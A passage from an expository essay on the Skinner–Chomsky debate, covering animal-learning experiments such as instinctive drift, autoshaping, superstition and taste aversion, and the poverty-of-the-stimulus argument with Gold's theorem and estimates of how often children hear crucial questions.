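The same test is useful for explanations based on training data. A language model learns from so much text that someone who searches hard enough will probably find something in it that resembles almost any reply. If someone explains a model's rudeness by pointing to rude passages in the data, we should ask whether they would have found polite passages if the model had been polite. OpenAI's explanation of the goblins does better on this test because the company could examine the reward and see that it favored goblins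 without counting goblins in the finished model's answers.

### What counts as reinforcement

Chomsky accepted Skinner's definition of a reinforcer as suitable for studying schedules of reinforcement. But the definition makes the basic law of conditioning a tautology, since the law then means only that events that strengthen behavior strengthen it. The claim that people cannot learn to speak without reinforcement could still have some content, depending on what counts as reinforcement.

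*Verbal Behavior* uses the term "reinforcement" very broadly. A child playing alone who imitates an airplane is automatically reinforced by getting the sound right, and a writer is reinforced by readers who may live centuries later. People can be reinforced by bringing bad news or by describing pleasant events that haven't happened, and they can reinforce someone else by keeping quiet and paying attention. Chomsky observed that, in this usage, a person can be reinforced without having done anything, and by an event that never took place. He concluded that "X is reinforced by Y" had come to mean that X wants Y, likes it, or wishes that it were so.

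He also described experiments in which animals learned without the usual rewards:

- Rats that had explored a maze without food made far fewer errors, once food was introduced, than rats that hadn't explored it.
- Monkeys learned to tell objects apart when the only reward was 30 seconds of looking out of a window.
- Young birds of some species follow a moving object soon after hatching and come to prefer it to others, with no observable reward.

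These results are a problem for the theory that learning requires the reduction of a drive such as hunger. MacCorquodale correctly objected that this was not Skinner's theory, and Chomsky himself mentions in passing that Skinner explicitly rejected it. For Skinner, if a view from a window keeps a monkey working, the view is a reinforcer and needs no further explanation. MacCorquodale similarly objected to Chomsky's statement that Skinner measured the strength of a response by its rate during extinction, a measure MacCorquodale associated with other behaviorists.

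But if this defense counts whatever keeps an animal working as a reinforcer by definition, no experiment could find learning without reinforcement. Chomsky wrote in a footnote that, in Skinner's sense of the word, neither these results "nor any conceivable others" could count against Skinner.

Here too, an experimenter can find out whether the view from the window strengthens one thing the monkey does, such as pulling a chain, and then predict that it will strengthen something else. The evidence that the view is a reinforcer would then be independent of the behavior the view is supposed to explain. This works well with food and hungry pigeons. Nobody had such evidence for the child in the nursery or the writer whose readers live in a later century, so Chomsky's criticism holds for much of *Verbal Behavior* but hardly affects Skinner's laboratory work.

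### How children come to talk

Chomsky also denied that children need careful training to speak. A young child of immigrants may pick up a second language from other children in the street very quickly and with a perfect accent, while the parents keep practicing and never quite get it right. Children also learn words from television and from listening to adults who aren't talking to them. Adults understand new sentences whenever they read a newspaper. Chomsky offered these as common observations, without counts, but they are enough to refute the view that parents must shape each sentence as an experimenter shapes a pigeon's peck.

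It isn't clear that Skinner thought children need "meticulous training" to learn a language. Chomsky took the phrase from a 1941 book by two other psychologists, Neal Miller and John Dollard. Skinner held that the reactions of a community shape all verbal forms, and a community can react without intending to teach. For example, a child's playmates hand over the ball when they understand the request and look blank when they don't. So the speed at which children learn a language in the street is compatible with Skinner's view, or at least with a relaxed version of it.

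Skinner's account has more trouble explaining why young children tend to lose a foreign accent. He maintained that speakers become only as accurate as their community requires, but playmates would understand a child with a slight accent, and most would hand over the ball when asked. Chomsky mentions the loss of accents later in the review, and it is a better argument than his remarks about careful parents.

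Chomsky acknowledged that reinforcement "undoubtedly plays a significant role," alongside observation, curiosity, a strong tendency to imitate, and an ability to generalize that might be largely inborn or might itself develop through learning. *How Much of Language Acquisition Does Operant Conditioning Explain?* criticizes textbooks for often presenting the debate as if Chomsky had won, though it grants that Skinner overstated his case.

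Chomsky's most damaging criticism of Skinner's account of new sentences concerns its use of frames with open slots. "Friendly young dogs seem harmless" and "furiously sleep ideas green colorless" have the endings *-ly*, *-s* and *-less* in the same places, but only the first is an English sentence. "Struggling artists can be a nuisance" and "marking papers can be a nuisance" also look alike, but if "can be" is replaced, the first needs "are" and the second needs "is". A speaker who had learned only the visible frame wouldn't know which verb to use.

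Skinner's defenders can fairly say that a grammar doesn't explain why a particular person made a particular remark. Chomsky agreed. He thought of a grammar as a description of what people know when they can tell sentences from nonsentences, and he considered it hopelessly premature to study the causes of individual remarks. To that extent, the two men were asking different questions. But Skinner had also used frames to explain how people produce sentences they have never heard, and frames don't explain that.

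### The argument that came later

The 1959 review does not contain the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument, that children hear too little to single out the grammar they end up with, although people often credit the review with it. For instance, the article on operant conditioning attributes an example about how statements relate to questions to Chomsky's rebuttal of Skinner, but the review contains no such example.

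The review hints that children have an inborn capacity for grammar. Chomsky wrote that children construct a very complex grammar in an astonishingly short time, in much the same way as one another and largely regardless of intelligence. This suggested to him that human beings are "somehow specially designed" to do it. He thought researchers might eventually study what built-in structure a system would need to reach the grammar from the data and in the time available, but that nobody could seriously pose the question yet. He also speculated that a brain might use the same inborn procedure to produce the rules of Chinese from Chinese sentences and the rules of English from English ones. This was his answer to people who thought it enough to point out that children speak the language of those around them.

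All of this is about speed and uniformity. Chomsky gave no case in which the sentences children hear fit two different rules and children reliably choose one of them, which he would have needed to argue from the poverty of the stimulus. He even assumed that children learn from nonsentences as well as sentences, because other people correct them, whereas the later argument relies on children getting little correction.

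The lamp with three switches shows how much that assumption matters, because hearing only correct sentences is like seeing only the switch patterns that turn the lamp on. A learner who saw four patterns with the lamp off and two with it on was left with 4 of the 256 possible rules. A learner who saw only the two patterns with it on would be left with 64.

In his preface to a 1967 reprint, *A Review of B. F. Skinner's Verbal Behavior*, Chomsky found little of substance to change. He said that his target had been behaviorist speculation in general more than Skinner in particular, and that he would now be less hesitant about the alternative he had sketched, which concerned the child's own contribution to learning language.

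### Who was answering whom

Chomsky complained in 1967 that nobody had tried to answer his criticisms. MacCorquodale's article came out three years later, and Skinner was glad of it. In the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Cumulative Record. Chapter 26* (2023), Skinner admits that he had no doubt been "shirking a responsibility" by not replying himself.

Chomsky answered MacCorquodale in a footnote to *The Case Against B.F. Skinner* (1971), his long attack in *The New York Review of Books* on Skinner's *Beyond Freedom and Dignity* (1971). MacCorquodale had pointed out that the review presented no data to disprove Skinner's claims. Chomsky replied that he had not been trying to disprove them. His point was that they are plainly false if taken literally and empty if not. Interviewed by Javier Virués-Ortega for *The Case Against B. F. Skinner 45 Years Later* (2006), Chomsky still stood by the review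 and referred to the footnote as his reply to MacCorquodale and other critics.

Whether Chomsky needed data depends on which of Skinner's claims he was criticizing. No experiment could test the claim that subtle properties of a painting control the word "Dutch" if the analyst chooses the properties afterward, so it would be unreasonable to ask Chomsky for one. But the claim that children's speech becomes only as accurate as their listeners require is definite enough to test, and an anecdote about immigrant families, however plausible, is weak evidence against it. MacCorquodale had a point about that claim, and the footnote doesn't answer him.

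The review's reputation probably doesn't rest on its arguments alone. *Skinner and Chomsky thirty years later*, a historical study, attributes the eclipse of Skinner's approach to intellectual taste, the legacy of the 1960s, the appeal of humanism, and how linguists saw their discipline. The argument has continued since. In *Verbal Behavior Reconsidered* (2024), the Association for Behavior Analysis International recommended a four-part series of interviews between Chomsky and the behavior analyst Charles Catania. Chatbots have also led several recent papers to reopen the debate, including *Do Large Language Models Vindicate Skinner's Approach to Language?*

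Skinner's book never inspired as much basic research as his work with animals, but according to *A Modern Collaborative Behavior Analytic Approach to Incidental Naming*, it became the foundation for treatments for language delays in young children. A therapist using this approach might hold back a child's juice until the child says "juice", and count how often the child says it. The therapist picks the reinforcer before the session starts, so the explanation passes the test that the painting example failed. If the child begins to ask for juice, reinforcement has very likely taught the child to ask. Success in the clinic doesn't show whether other children learn to ask in the same way.

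## 1961–1981: Animals that did not learn what they were rewarded for

Chomsky had accepted Skinner's animal experiments but objected to how he interpreted them. People who used Skinner's methods every day found problems in the animal work itself. Keller and Marian Breland, a married couple who had worked with Skinner in the 1940s, ran a business in Hot Springs, Arkansas, that trained animals for zoos, fairs, department stores and television commercials. By 1961 they had trained more than 6,000 animals of 38 species, including reindeer and whales. *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (Breland and Breland, 1961), whose title plays on that of Skinner's first book, described what had gone wrong in the training.

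### Coins and capsules

The Brelands tried to train one raccoon to pick up coins and drop them into a metal box for a display about saving money. It easily learned to pick up a single coin. When the Brelands added the box, it rubbed the coin against the inside, pulled it out and clutched it for several seconds before letting go and getting its food. When they then required two coins for each feeding, it spent seconds, sometimes minutes, rubbing the coins together and dipping them into the box. The raccoon got no food for this rubbing, but it got worse with time, and the Brelands gave up the display.

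Pigs learned to carry large wooden coins several feet to a "piggy bank", and usually had to deposit four or five coins for one feeding. At first a pig would run eagerly. Over weeks or months it slowed down, because it kept dropping the coin, rooting at it with its snout and tossing it in the air. Making the pig hungrier made this worse. Eventually it needed about ten minutes to move four coins six feet, and it no longer got enough to eat in a day. The same thing happened repeatedly with other pigs.

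Skinner's principles predict the opposite. Prompt delivery brought food soonest, so it should have replaced the dawdling. The delayed food could still have reinforced the rubbing and rooting, but that doesn't explain what happened with the Brelands' chickens, which had to peck a plastic capsule off a slide to get food. About a fifth of them began to grab the capsules, drag them into the cage and pound them on the floor. A chicken got no food for a capsule it had dragged in, yet some birds dragged in more than half. Most of them had pecked correctly while the capsules lay still, and started grabbing only when the capsules rolled toward them.

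The Brelands called the pattern instinctive drift. When a trained behavior is close to one of the animal's strong instinctive behaviors, it drifts toward the instinctive one, even if the animal loses food as a result. Pigs root for food, chickens break open seed pods and kill insects, and a raccoon's rubbing may remove the shell of a crayfish. Like Skinner's explanation of the remark "Dutch", this explanation came after the fact, but it has independent evidence, because pigs that have never seen a wooden coin also root.

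The paper is a trainers' report, without control groups. The Brelands picked their examples more or less at random from many failures and did not count how many raccoons or pigs failed. They kept using conditioning, since it still earned them their living, but they gave up the beliefs that an animal arrives as a blank slate, that differences between species hardly matter, and that any response can be conditioned about equally well to any stimulus. Skinner had never quite believed the first, but he relied heavily on the other two when he extended his conclusions from pigeons to people.

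In CattleDog Publishing's *Marian Breland Bailey interprets misbehavior of organisms*, Marian Breland recalls that biologists and anthropologists welcomed the paper, while some behavior analysts criticized it and thought the couple was abandoning the field. Skinner thought so too at first, but he and the couple later made up.

### Pecks that cost the bird its food

Unlike trainers, experimenters can exclude every accidental reward. *Toward a Modern View of Pavlovian Conditioning in Applied Behavior Analysis* (Lewon and Domjan, 2026) describes an experiment in which Paul Brown and Herbert Jenkins tested whether pigeons would learn to peck a lit disc, called a key, without the usual shaping. Brown and Jenkins lit the key for a few seconds and then gave the bird grain, whatever it had done. Of 70 pigeons, 68 pecked the key at some point in 160 trials, most of them for the first time between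 trials 20 and 40. Reinforcement can't explain a first peck, because it can only strengthen something the bird has already done. Pigeons did not reliably peck when the food came before the light or had no connection with it.

Reinforcement could still explain the later pecks, since grain came soon after them. In 1969 David and Harriet Williams removed this possibility. Their key lit up for six seconds before grain arrived, but a single peck turned off the light and cancelled the grain for that trial. All ten pigeons trained under this rule from the start began to peck, and nine of them persisted. The rule only slightly slowed other pigeons that had first earned grain by pecking, and they continued for more than 1,000 trials.

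Under this rule, a bird that pecks on 40% of trials gets 60% of the food, and a bird that does nothing gets all of it. According to Lesaint, Sigaud and Khamassi (2014), in *Accounting for Negative Automaintenance in Pigeons*, most of the Williamses' pigeons kept pecking and lost a significant amount of grain as a result. A later experiment by other researchers found much less of this pecking. In that experiment the key stayed lit after a peck, which may explain the difference. Lesaint and colleagues suspect that the pigeons also differed. They built a computer model with two learning systems, one that works out what each action leads to and one that attaches value to whatever predicts food and draws the animal toward it. They could reproduce both results by changing the balance between the systems. Because they tuned the model by hand, the match is only modest evidence that pigeons work this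 way.

Schwartz and Williams, in *The Role Of The Response-Reinforcer Contingency In Negative Automaintenance*, showed each pigeon a red key, on which pecks cancelled the food, and a white key, on which pecks made no difference. They matched the amount of food that came with each key. The pigeons were sensitive to this difference in the rules but still pecked the red key.

A second experiment suggests why. *Two Different Kinds Of Key Peck In The Pigeon* (Schwartz and Williams, 1972) measured how long each peck lasted. Pigeons made short pecks equally often whether or not these were rewarded, but the frequency of long pecks depended on their consequences. Schwartz and Williams concluded that short pecks come from the pigeon's normal way of feeding and that food triggers them directly. This fits poorly with Skinner's definition of an operant by its effect, because both kinds of peck close the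 same switch and look the same on a cumulative recorder, but only long pecks behave as an operant should.

Rats behaved much like the pigeons. When experimenters repeatedly extended a lever into the rats' boxes just before food arrived, the rats licked and gnawed the lever, although they did not have to touch it to get the food. When the lever came before pleasurable brain stimulation instead, rats mostly sniffed and pawed it. Rats seem to treat a sign of food partly as food, and the Brelands' pigs may have been doing the same with their coins.

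Lewon and Domjan point out that an experimenter can remove reinforcement and keep the pairing of light and food, as the Williamses did, but cannot do the reverse. Every bar press that earns food happens somewhere, so that place is also paired with food. It is therefore hard to determine how much of the pecking and pressing in Skinner's boxes came from reinforcement alone.

### Food on a timer

Skinner's *'Superstition' in the Pigeon* (1948) had seemed among the best evidence that reinforcement works automatically. Skinner fed eight hungry pigeons every 15 seconds regardless of what they did. Six developed rituals so distinct that two observers could agree on every instance. One bird turned counterclockwise, another thrust its head into an upper corner of the cage, and a third tossed its head as if lifting an invisible bar. Two swung their heads and bodies like pendulums, and the sixth made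 brushing movements toward the floor.

Skinner's explanation was that the birds moved at random and chance decided which movement became a ritual. If a bird happened to be turning when the food arrived, it turned more, which made it more likely to be turning when the food next arrived. One pigeon that had learned a sideways hop in this way made more than 10,000 hops after the food stopped. Skinner compared the birds to gamblers with lucky rituals and to the bowler who twists an arm after releasing the ball.

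Staddon and Simmelhag (1971), in *The "Superstition" Experiment*, kept a much closer record. Simmelhag watched the birds and pressed a button for each kind of action, such as preening or flapping, to record what each bird did in every second between feedings. Four pigeons got grain regardless of their behavior, either every 12 seconds or at irregular intervals averaging eight seconds, for between 72 and 137 daily sessions each. Soon after eating, the birds did things that varied from bird to bird, such as turning, flapping their wings or pecking the floor. As the next feeding approached, all four ended up pecking at the wall around the feeder.

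The strongest evidence against Skinner's account is how the pecking began. In the early sessions, three of the four birds mostly held their heads in the feeder opening, and this was what they were most often doing when food came. By Skinner's account, this behavior should have taken over, but pecking abruptly replaced it. One bird switched between its seventh and eighth sessions, having never pecked the wall before, and another switched in its 28th. No bird stopped pecking in the 45 to 140 sessions that followed. When the experimenters then made food depend on pecking a key, the pattern hardly changed. Staddon and Simmelhag suggested that the requirement may mainly determine where a pigeon pecks, and have little effect on the form or frequency of its pecks.

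They also suspected that some of Skinner's rituals were activities that come early in the interval, which are often the more striking ones. That can't be true of all of them, because Skinner's hopping bird hopped most as food came due. In the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Upon Further Reflection*, Skinner still says that he is "quite sure" of the observation, that he has often repeated it in lectures, and that the form of the ritual is unpredictable.

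Other experiments count against accidental reinforcement. Researchers trained pigeons to peck a key for food, then delivered food whether or not they pecked. The birds were already pecking when the free food began, so accidental reinforcement should have kept them pecking. According to the review *Bridging the gap between laboratory and applied research on response‐independent schedules*, pecking often fell to nearly zero.

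Nobody has a complete replacement for Skinner's explanation. When Timberlake and Lucas (1985) repeated the experiment, their pigeons also came to behave alike, but what they did just before food differed from what Staddon and Simmelhag had seen. Staddon and Simmelhag admitted that the idea that animals treat a sign of food as food did not explain every case. They proposed one set of principles to describe which behaviors a situation produces in a given animal, and another to describe how reinforcement eliminates most of them. Skinner had studied the second and largely treated the first as a matter of chance.

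### Taste, light and noise

Built-in structure affects what an animal concludes as well as what it does, as Garcia and Koelling (1966) showed in *Relation of cue to consequence in avoidance learning*. Their rats drank water sweetened with saccharin from a spout, and each lick also set off a light and a noise. The experimenters then gave some rats an electric shock and made others ill with X-rays or a toxin. Later they offered the rats either sweet water alone or unsweetened water with the light and noise.

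| What followed drinking | Sweet water | Bright, noisy water |
|---|---|---|
| Illness | rats avoid it | rats drink it |
| Shock | rats avoid it much less | rats avoid it |

This is the lamp problem with real animals. A rat that fell ill had met the taste, the light and the noise together, so its experience fitted "the taste is dangerous" and "the light and noise are dangerous" equally well. The rats reliably learned to avoid the taste. Rats that were shocked instead had equally ambiguous evidence, but they learned to avoid the light and noise. Chomsky's 1959 review contained no case like this.

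The crossed pattern also rules out the simplest explanation, that rats notice some cues more than others. Suppose each cue $c$ had a fixed noticeability $a_c$ and each outcome $o$ a fixed power $b_o$, and the strength of learning were their product, $a_c b_o$. Rats that became ill learned more about taste than about noise, so $a_{\text{taste}} > a_{\text{noise}}$. Shocked rats should then also have learned more about taste, but they learned less. The strength of learning must therefore depend on the particular pair of cue and outcome, not just on a separate value for each.

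Garcia (1981) recalls that several journals rejected the paper. Some reviewers said it had too many treatments, others said it had too few, and one complained that nobody knew how X-rays worked as a reinforcer. Garcia's group repeated the test using food pellets, with size and taste as the cues. Shock made rats avoid pellets of a certain size, and illness made them avoid a certain taste.

*The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect*, a history of the work, explains that the original experiment lacked important controls, though later research supplied them. One worry is that illness might make a rat wary of any strong taste, and shock might make it wary of any noise, without the rat connecting the taste with the illness or the noise with the shock. An environmental determinist might add that the rats had already learned from an earlier meal that bad food causes illness. That is possible,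 but laboratory rats usually eat the same safe chow all their lives, so they have had few chances to learn it.

### Prepared and unprepared learning

In *On the Generality of the Laws of Learning*, Seligman (1970) asked why psychologists had trained rats with bars and dogs with metronomes, which the animals don't encounter in the wild. He answered that psychologists had assumed all cues, responses and outcomes were about equally easy to connect. If so, an artificial task reveals the same laws as a natural one, and studying a pigeon reveals them as well as studying a person. Macmillan's psychology textbook quotes the psychologist Gregory Kimble, who stated this assumption confidently in 1956 when he wrote that just about any activity an organism is capable of can be conditioned to any stimulus it can perceive.

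Seligman proposed instead that connections lie on a scale, according to how much experience an animal needs to learn them. Evolution has prepared animals to make some connections, left them unprepared for others and made them "contraprepared" for a third group, which they learn with great difficulty or never. For a rat, the connection between taste and illness is at the prepared end, and the one between taste and shock is toward the other end. Bar pressing for food was supposed to be in the middle.

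Measured that way, preparedness could be as empty an explanation as musical ability. If quick learning is the only sign of preparation, "rats learn this quickly because they are prepared to" adds nothing. The idea needs to predict something further. In a later note on the paper, Seligman (1980) suggests that it might, because the laws of learning may themselves vary with preparedness, and different bodily and mental mechanisms may underlie different parts of the scale.

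That is the bolder of two possibilities, and the experiments here don't establish it. The rats may well have learned about illness and shock by the same process at very different rates. Skinner's schedules would then still produce their typical curves, but the general law would need a separate number for every combination of species, cue and outcome, which someone would have to measure or infer from how the animal lives. The Brelands had reached much the same view in practice, concluding after 14 years that nobody could adequately predict or control a species' behavior without knowing its instincts, evolutionary history and place in nature.

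### Skinner's three kinds of selection

Skinner could draw on his earlier writing to answer all this. In 1953 he had compared reinforcement to natural selection, since both keep some variations and discard others because of their consequences. In his novel *Walden Two* (1948), the founder of an ideal community says that its ten-year-olds have a range of IQs, though they have all had the same environment since birth.

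Skinner took up the question in "The Phylogeny and Ontogeny of Behavior" (1966). Phylogeny is the history of a species and ontogeny that of an individual. In the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Contingencies of Reinforcement*, which quotes the essay, he describes the analyst's job as finding the variables, "genetic or environmental," that make a behavior probable, and then predicting or controlling it. Midgley (1997) quotes a later remark in which Skinner denied believing in a strict division between inherited and learned behavior. But he thought the two kinds of contingency, meaning the conditions under which consequences select behavior, were easy to separate. The Brelands' feeding selected the pig's carrying of coins, and the survival of pigs that rooted selected its rooting. Both can affect what the pig does at a given moment.

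*Selection by Consequences* (Skinner, 1981) added the evolution of cultures as a third level of selection, alongside natural selection, which acts on species, and reinforcement, which acts on individuals during their lives. Cultures evolve as groups with useful practices do better than groups without them. In Skinner's view, selection at this level depends on the effect on the group, whatever rewards the individual members get. Reinforcement is itself a product of natural selection, because animals that could learn from consequences survived in surroundings that changed too fast for instinct. A species that learns quickly then needs fewer instincts, so learning can replace them as well as add to them. Skinner remarked in passing that machines built by living things can undergo selection too.

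This is a considerable concession. Skinner had applied his animal results to speech partly because they seemed to differ so little between species, but a theory with three levels has to allow for the kind of differences that the Brelands and Garcia found. It also makes instinct a legitimate part of an explanation, whereas the earlier books had mostly set it aside.

Skinner kept the principle that the causes of behavior lie outside the organism and in the past. In his earlier formula, $b = f(g(h))$, behavior depended on the individual's history $h$, while $f$ and $g$ belonged to the organism. Now $f$ and $g$ have a history as well. If $e$ stands for everything that happened to the animal's ancestors, then

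$$b = F(h, e)$$

and there is again no need to mention what is inside. As an account of where behavior ultimately comes from, this is hard to fault. As a method of prediction it is much weaker than the original, because an experimenter can arrange $h$ but can't rerun $e$, and usually has to guess at it from the animal as it is now. Nobody could have worked out from the history of pigs that wooden coins would set them rooting without knowing quite a lot about pigs.

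Selection also needs variants to select from, and the toy evolution of Ebtekar and colleagues did no better than chance when every variant was equally common at the start. Staddon and Simmelhag's principles of variation address how variants arise within a single animal's lifetime. Skinner's three levels explain more about why some variants last than about which variants appear.

None of these experiments involved speech. Feeding and illness have mattered to animals for hundreds of millions of years, so it isn't surprising that evolution shaped how animals learn about them. Language is far more recent, and a critic of Skinner would need separate evidence that evolution similarly shaped how children learn it. Skinner gave evolution a small part in the origin of speech. He supposed that the vocal muscles had at some point come under the control of reinforcement, as the hand muscles already had,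 and he thought culture accounted for most of the rest.

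## 1965–2011: The argument that children hear too little to learn grammar from speech alone

Garcia's rats had drawn one conclusion from an experience that was consistent with two, and Chomsky needed a similar case for children learning to speak. He offered the best-known candidate, how English speakers turn statements into questions, in *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), and wrote about it eight or nine times in all. In 1980 he called the general line of reasoning "the argument from poverty of the stimulus", a name still in use.

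### The argument in five steps

Chomsky's followers rarely state the argument the same way twice. Pullum and Scholz (2002), in *Empirical assessment of stimulus poverty arguments*, counted thirteen claims that writers combine in different mixtures. For example, children learn to talk quickly, nearly all of them succeed, they hear slips of the tongue as well as proper sentences, and nobody rewards them for better grammar. Pullum and Scholz picked out the version they thought strongest:

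1. Children learn their first language either from experience, using the same general methods by which they learn other things, or with the help of inborn information about language.
2. A child who learned only from experience could never learn anything without meeting the crucial evidence for it.
3. But children do learn some things about their language without meeting the crucial evidence.
4. So children do not learn language from experience alone.
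5. So they have inborn information about language.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, and most of the dispute has been about the third. The British linguist Geoffrey Sampson objected that this premise contradicts itself, because if a linguist knows a fact about English from evidence, then the evidence exists and a child could have used it too. Pullum and Scholz answered on Chomsky's behalf that the evidence may be so rare that a typical child won't hear it, even though a linguist who searches hard will find it.

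Anyone who uses the argument must then state exactly what fact about grammar children come to know, identify the sentences that would teach it, and show that a learner who relied on experience would need them. They must also show that children don't hear those sentences and that they learn the fact anyway.

### Two rules for asking a question

To turn "The man will leave" into a question, English speakers say "Will the man leave?" The word "will" is an auxiliary, a helping verb like "is", "can" or "did", and the question has it at the front. At least two rules would produce this:

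- **First-auxiliary rule:** move the first auxiliary in the statement to the front.
- **Main-auxiliary rule:** move the auxiliary that belongs to the main clause to the front.

The two rules produce the same question in nearly every case a small child hears. They differ only when another auxiliary comes before the main one, as in "The man who did read the book will leave." The first-auxiliary rule gives "Did the man who read the book will leave?", which is not English. The main-auxiliary rule gives "Will the man who did read the book leave?" *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument for Neural Language Models* (Yang, Bisazza and colleagues, 2026) uses this last question as an example. Linguists call the main-auxiliary rule structure-dependent because a speaker has to know how the words group into phrases to apply it, whereas the first-auxiliary rule requires only the order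 of the words.

Chomsky thought the first-auxiliary rule was simpler to compute, so a learner without guidance should try it first. He also claimed that people might live much or all of their lives without hearing a question that distinguishes the rules, and still form one correctly the first time they needed to. In 1975 he concluded that a child's mind contains an instruction to build structure-dependent rules and ignore all others.

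Pullum and Scholz noticed that if the crucial questions are so rare, ordinary conversation won't reveal which rule a speaker has learned. Some adults could have the wrong rule and never show it. To find out what children know, researchers have to get them to ask the rare kind of question.

### Asking Jabba

Crain and Nakayama (1987) did this in *Structure Dependence in Grammar Formation*. They tested 30 children aged 3 years 2 months to 5 years 11 months, split by age into two groups of 15. One experimenter operated a doll of Jabba the Hutt from *Star Wars*, while the other showed pictures and gave instructions such as "Ask Jabba if the boy who is watching Mickey Mouse is happy." The child asked the question and Jabba answered yes or no. If Jabba answered correctly, the child pretended to feed him.

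After three easy practice questions, each child tried six sentences on which the rules disagree. A child using the first-auxiliary rule would have said "Is the boy who watching Mickey Mouse is happy?" No child made that mistake in up to 180 attempts. A common mistake was instead to put an auxiliary at the front without removing one, as in "Is the boy who is watching Mickey Mouse is happy?" Nearly all the test sentences contained "is" twice, so this mistake does not show which "is" the child had copied. Crain and Nakayama ran a second experiment on the mistakes and concluded that children "unerringly" choose structure-dependent rules. The children were also given a two-clause sentence on which the rules agree, "The big dog is scaring the cat that is shaking." They got it wrong in only 2 of 28 responses, so an extra clause alone was not enough to confuse them.

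"Unerringly" is a little too strong. In similar experiments in 2008, Ben Ambridge, Caroline Rowland and Julian Pine found that children occasionally make first-auxiliary mistakes, though much less often than one would expect if children usually started with the wrong rule.

The experiment does not show why children avoid the rule. Three-year-olds have heard millions of words, so their success doesn't show that they were born with the knowledge. The children also may not have been following a rule of grammar. The psychologist Steven Pinker pointed out to Crain and Nakayama that a clause like "who is watching Mickey Mouse" usually contains something the listener already knows. A child who avoided taking words out of such background clauses would ask the same questions as a child with the main-auxiliary rule. Crain and Nakayama suggested a test with sentences like "Every boy who is tall is taught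 to play basketball", which do not presuppose any particular boys. They guessed that children would still form the questions correctly, but did not run the test.

### Gold's theorem

A child might start with the wrong rule and drop it later. Crain and Nakayama thought this unlikely, because adults seldom correct children's grammar and children take little notice when they do. Some children start making mistakes like "Who deaded my kitty cat?" at about three, and such mistakes can continue until at least seven. Hearing the right questions may not help either. A child could learn that "Will the man who did read the book leave?" is correct and still think that the form produced by the wrong rule is correct too, because children get examples of what is allowed but not of what isn't.

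In 1967 E. Mark Gold proved a theorem about learners in this position. He treated a language as a set of sentences. The learner knows which languages are possible and has to find out which of them it is hearing. It gets correct sentences one at a time, in any order and with any repetitions, as long as every sentence of the language eventually appears. After each sentence it guesses the language. It succeeds if, from some point on, its guess is right and never changes.

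Let $L_0$ be the language whose only sentence is "It is old." Let $L_1$ also contain "It is very old", let $L_2$ add "It is very, very old", and so on. Let $L_\infty$ allow any number of "very"s. Suppose some learner can learn each of the finite languages $L_0, L_1, L_2, \ldots$, and a malicious speaker sets out to confuse it.

The speaker repeats "It is old" until the learner guesses $L_0$, which it must eventually do if it can learn $L_0$. The speaker then adds "It is very old" and repeats the two sentences until the learner guesses $L_1$. Next comes "It is very, very old", and so on forever. Every sentence of $L_\infty$ turns up eventually, so the speaker has presented $L_\infty$ fairly. But the learner has changed its guess infinitely often, so it has failed to learn $L_\infty$. A learner that guesses $L_\infty$ and sticks to it can also fail, because if the language is really $L_2$,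 no correct sentence will ever contradict the guess.

The same argument works for any collection that contains all the finite languages and at least one infinite one. That covers most of the standard families of grammars in linguistics and computer science. Gold also showed that these families become learnable if someone tells the learner which strings of words are not sentences.

Many people took Gold's theorem as a proof that children must be born knowing which languages are possible. Pullum and Scholz thought this "grossly overstates" what Gold had shown, and there are good reasons to agree with them. The theorem requires the learner to succeed with every possible order of sentences, including orders chosen to confuse it, but parents don't try to confuse their children. The theorem also gives the learner no way to learn from what it doesn't hear.

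In 1969 James Horning, a computer scientist, replaced the malicious speaker with one who picks sentences at random according to fixed probabilities. Silence then becomes evidence. Suppose that in $L_\infty$ each further "very" has a probability of one half. A sentence will then contain no more than two of them with probability 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 = 7/8. If a learner hears 100 sentences and none has more than two, the probability of this under $L_\infty$ is

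$$\left(\tfrac{7}{8}\right)^{100} \approx 0.0000016$$

or about one in 630,000. The learner can reasonably conclude that three "very"s are not allowed, although nobody has said so. Horning proved that a learner who weighs the simplicity of a grammar against how well it fits the sample will almost certainly reach a correct one in the end. His result covered grammars that nest phrases inside phrases and attach a probability to each step. In 2007 Nick Chater and Paul Vitányi extended this kind of result to a much wider range of languages, for an idealized learner that prefers short descriptions.

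These results show that learning grammar from correct sentences alone is possible in principle, but not that a real child could do it. Horning's learner has to search through an enormous number of grammars, and Chater and Vitányi's has to do calculations that no computer can complete. Neither result guarantees success with the amount of speech a child hears by age three, so the question of how much evidence children get remains.

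### Counting the crucial questions

Chomsky had said that the crucial questions hardly ever occur, but he had not counted them. Pullum and Scholz searched the *Wall Street Journal*, and the fifteenth question they checked was the first of this kind: "How fundamental are the changes these events portend?" They also found examples in Oscar Wilde, in the television comedy *Mork and Mindy*, and in what adults said to a two-year-old called Nina, such as "Where's the other dolly that was in here?"

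Their estimate of the total starts from a study of 42 families by Betty Hart and Todd Risley. By the age of three, a child in a family on welfare has heard about 10 million words, against 30 million for a child of professional parents. At four words per utterance, 10 million words make 2.5 million utterances, and about 30% of those are questions. If 1% of the questions are of the crucial kind, then even the child who hears least has met

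$$2{,}500{,}000 \times 0.30 \times 0.01 = 7{,}500$$

of them. Pullum and Scholz added that even if they were wrong by a factor of ten, there would still be 750, and asked why that wouldn't be enough.

Legate and Yang (2002) replied in *Empirical re-assessment of stimulus poverty arguments* that newspapers are a poor guide to what toddlers hear, and that Pullum and Scholz had taken their examples from the recording of Nina, out of 56, with the most crucial questions. In all 56 recordings, Legate and Yang found 14 crucial questions in 46,499 sentences. In the recordings of another child, Adam, they found 4 in 20,372. All of these began with words such as "where" or "what", so none was a yes/no question like those Chomsky had discussed.

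A third estimate, from a larger collection of British speech and writing, is about one crucial question every ten days (Sampson 2002, *Exploring the richness of the stimulus*, as recounted in King 2024, *Large Language Models and the Rationalist-Empiricist Debate*). The table applies the two counts from children's recordings to the 2.5 million utterances that Pullum and Scholz used.

| Source of the estimate | Crucial questions heard by age three |
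|---|---|
| Pullum and Scholz, 1% of questions | 7,500 |
| Legate and Yang, Nina's recordings | about 750 |
| Legate and Yang, Adam's recordings | about 490 |
| Sampson, one every ten days | about 110 |

Nina's recordings give almost exactly 750 examples, the number Pullum and Scholz had allowed for in case they were badly wrong. So the two sides are closer on the number than the tone of their exchange suggests, and they mainly disagree about whether several hundred examples are enough.

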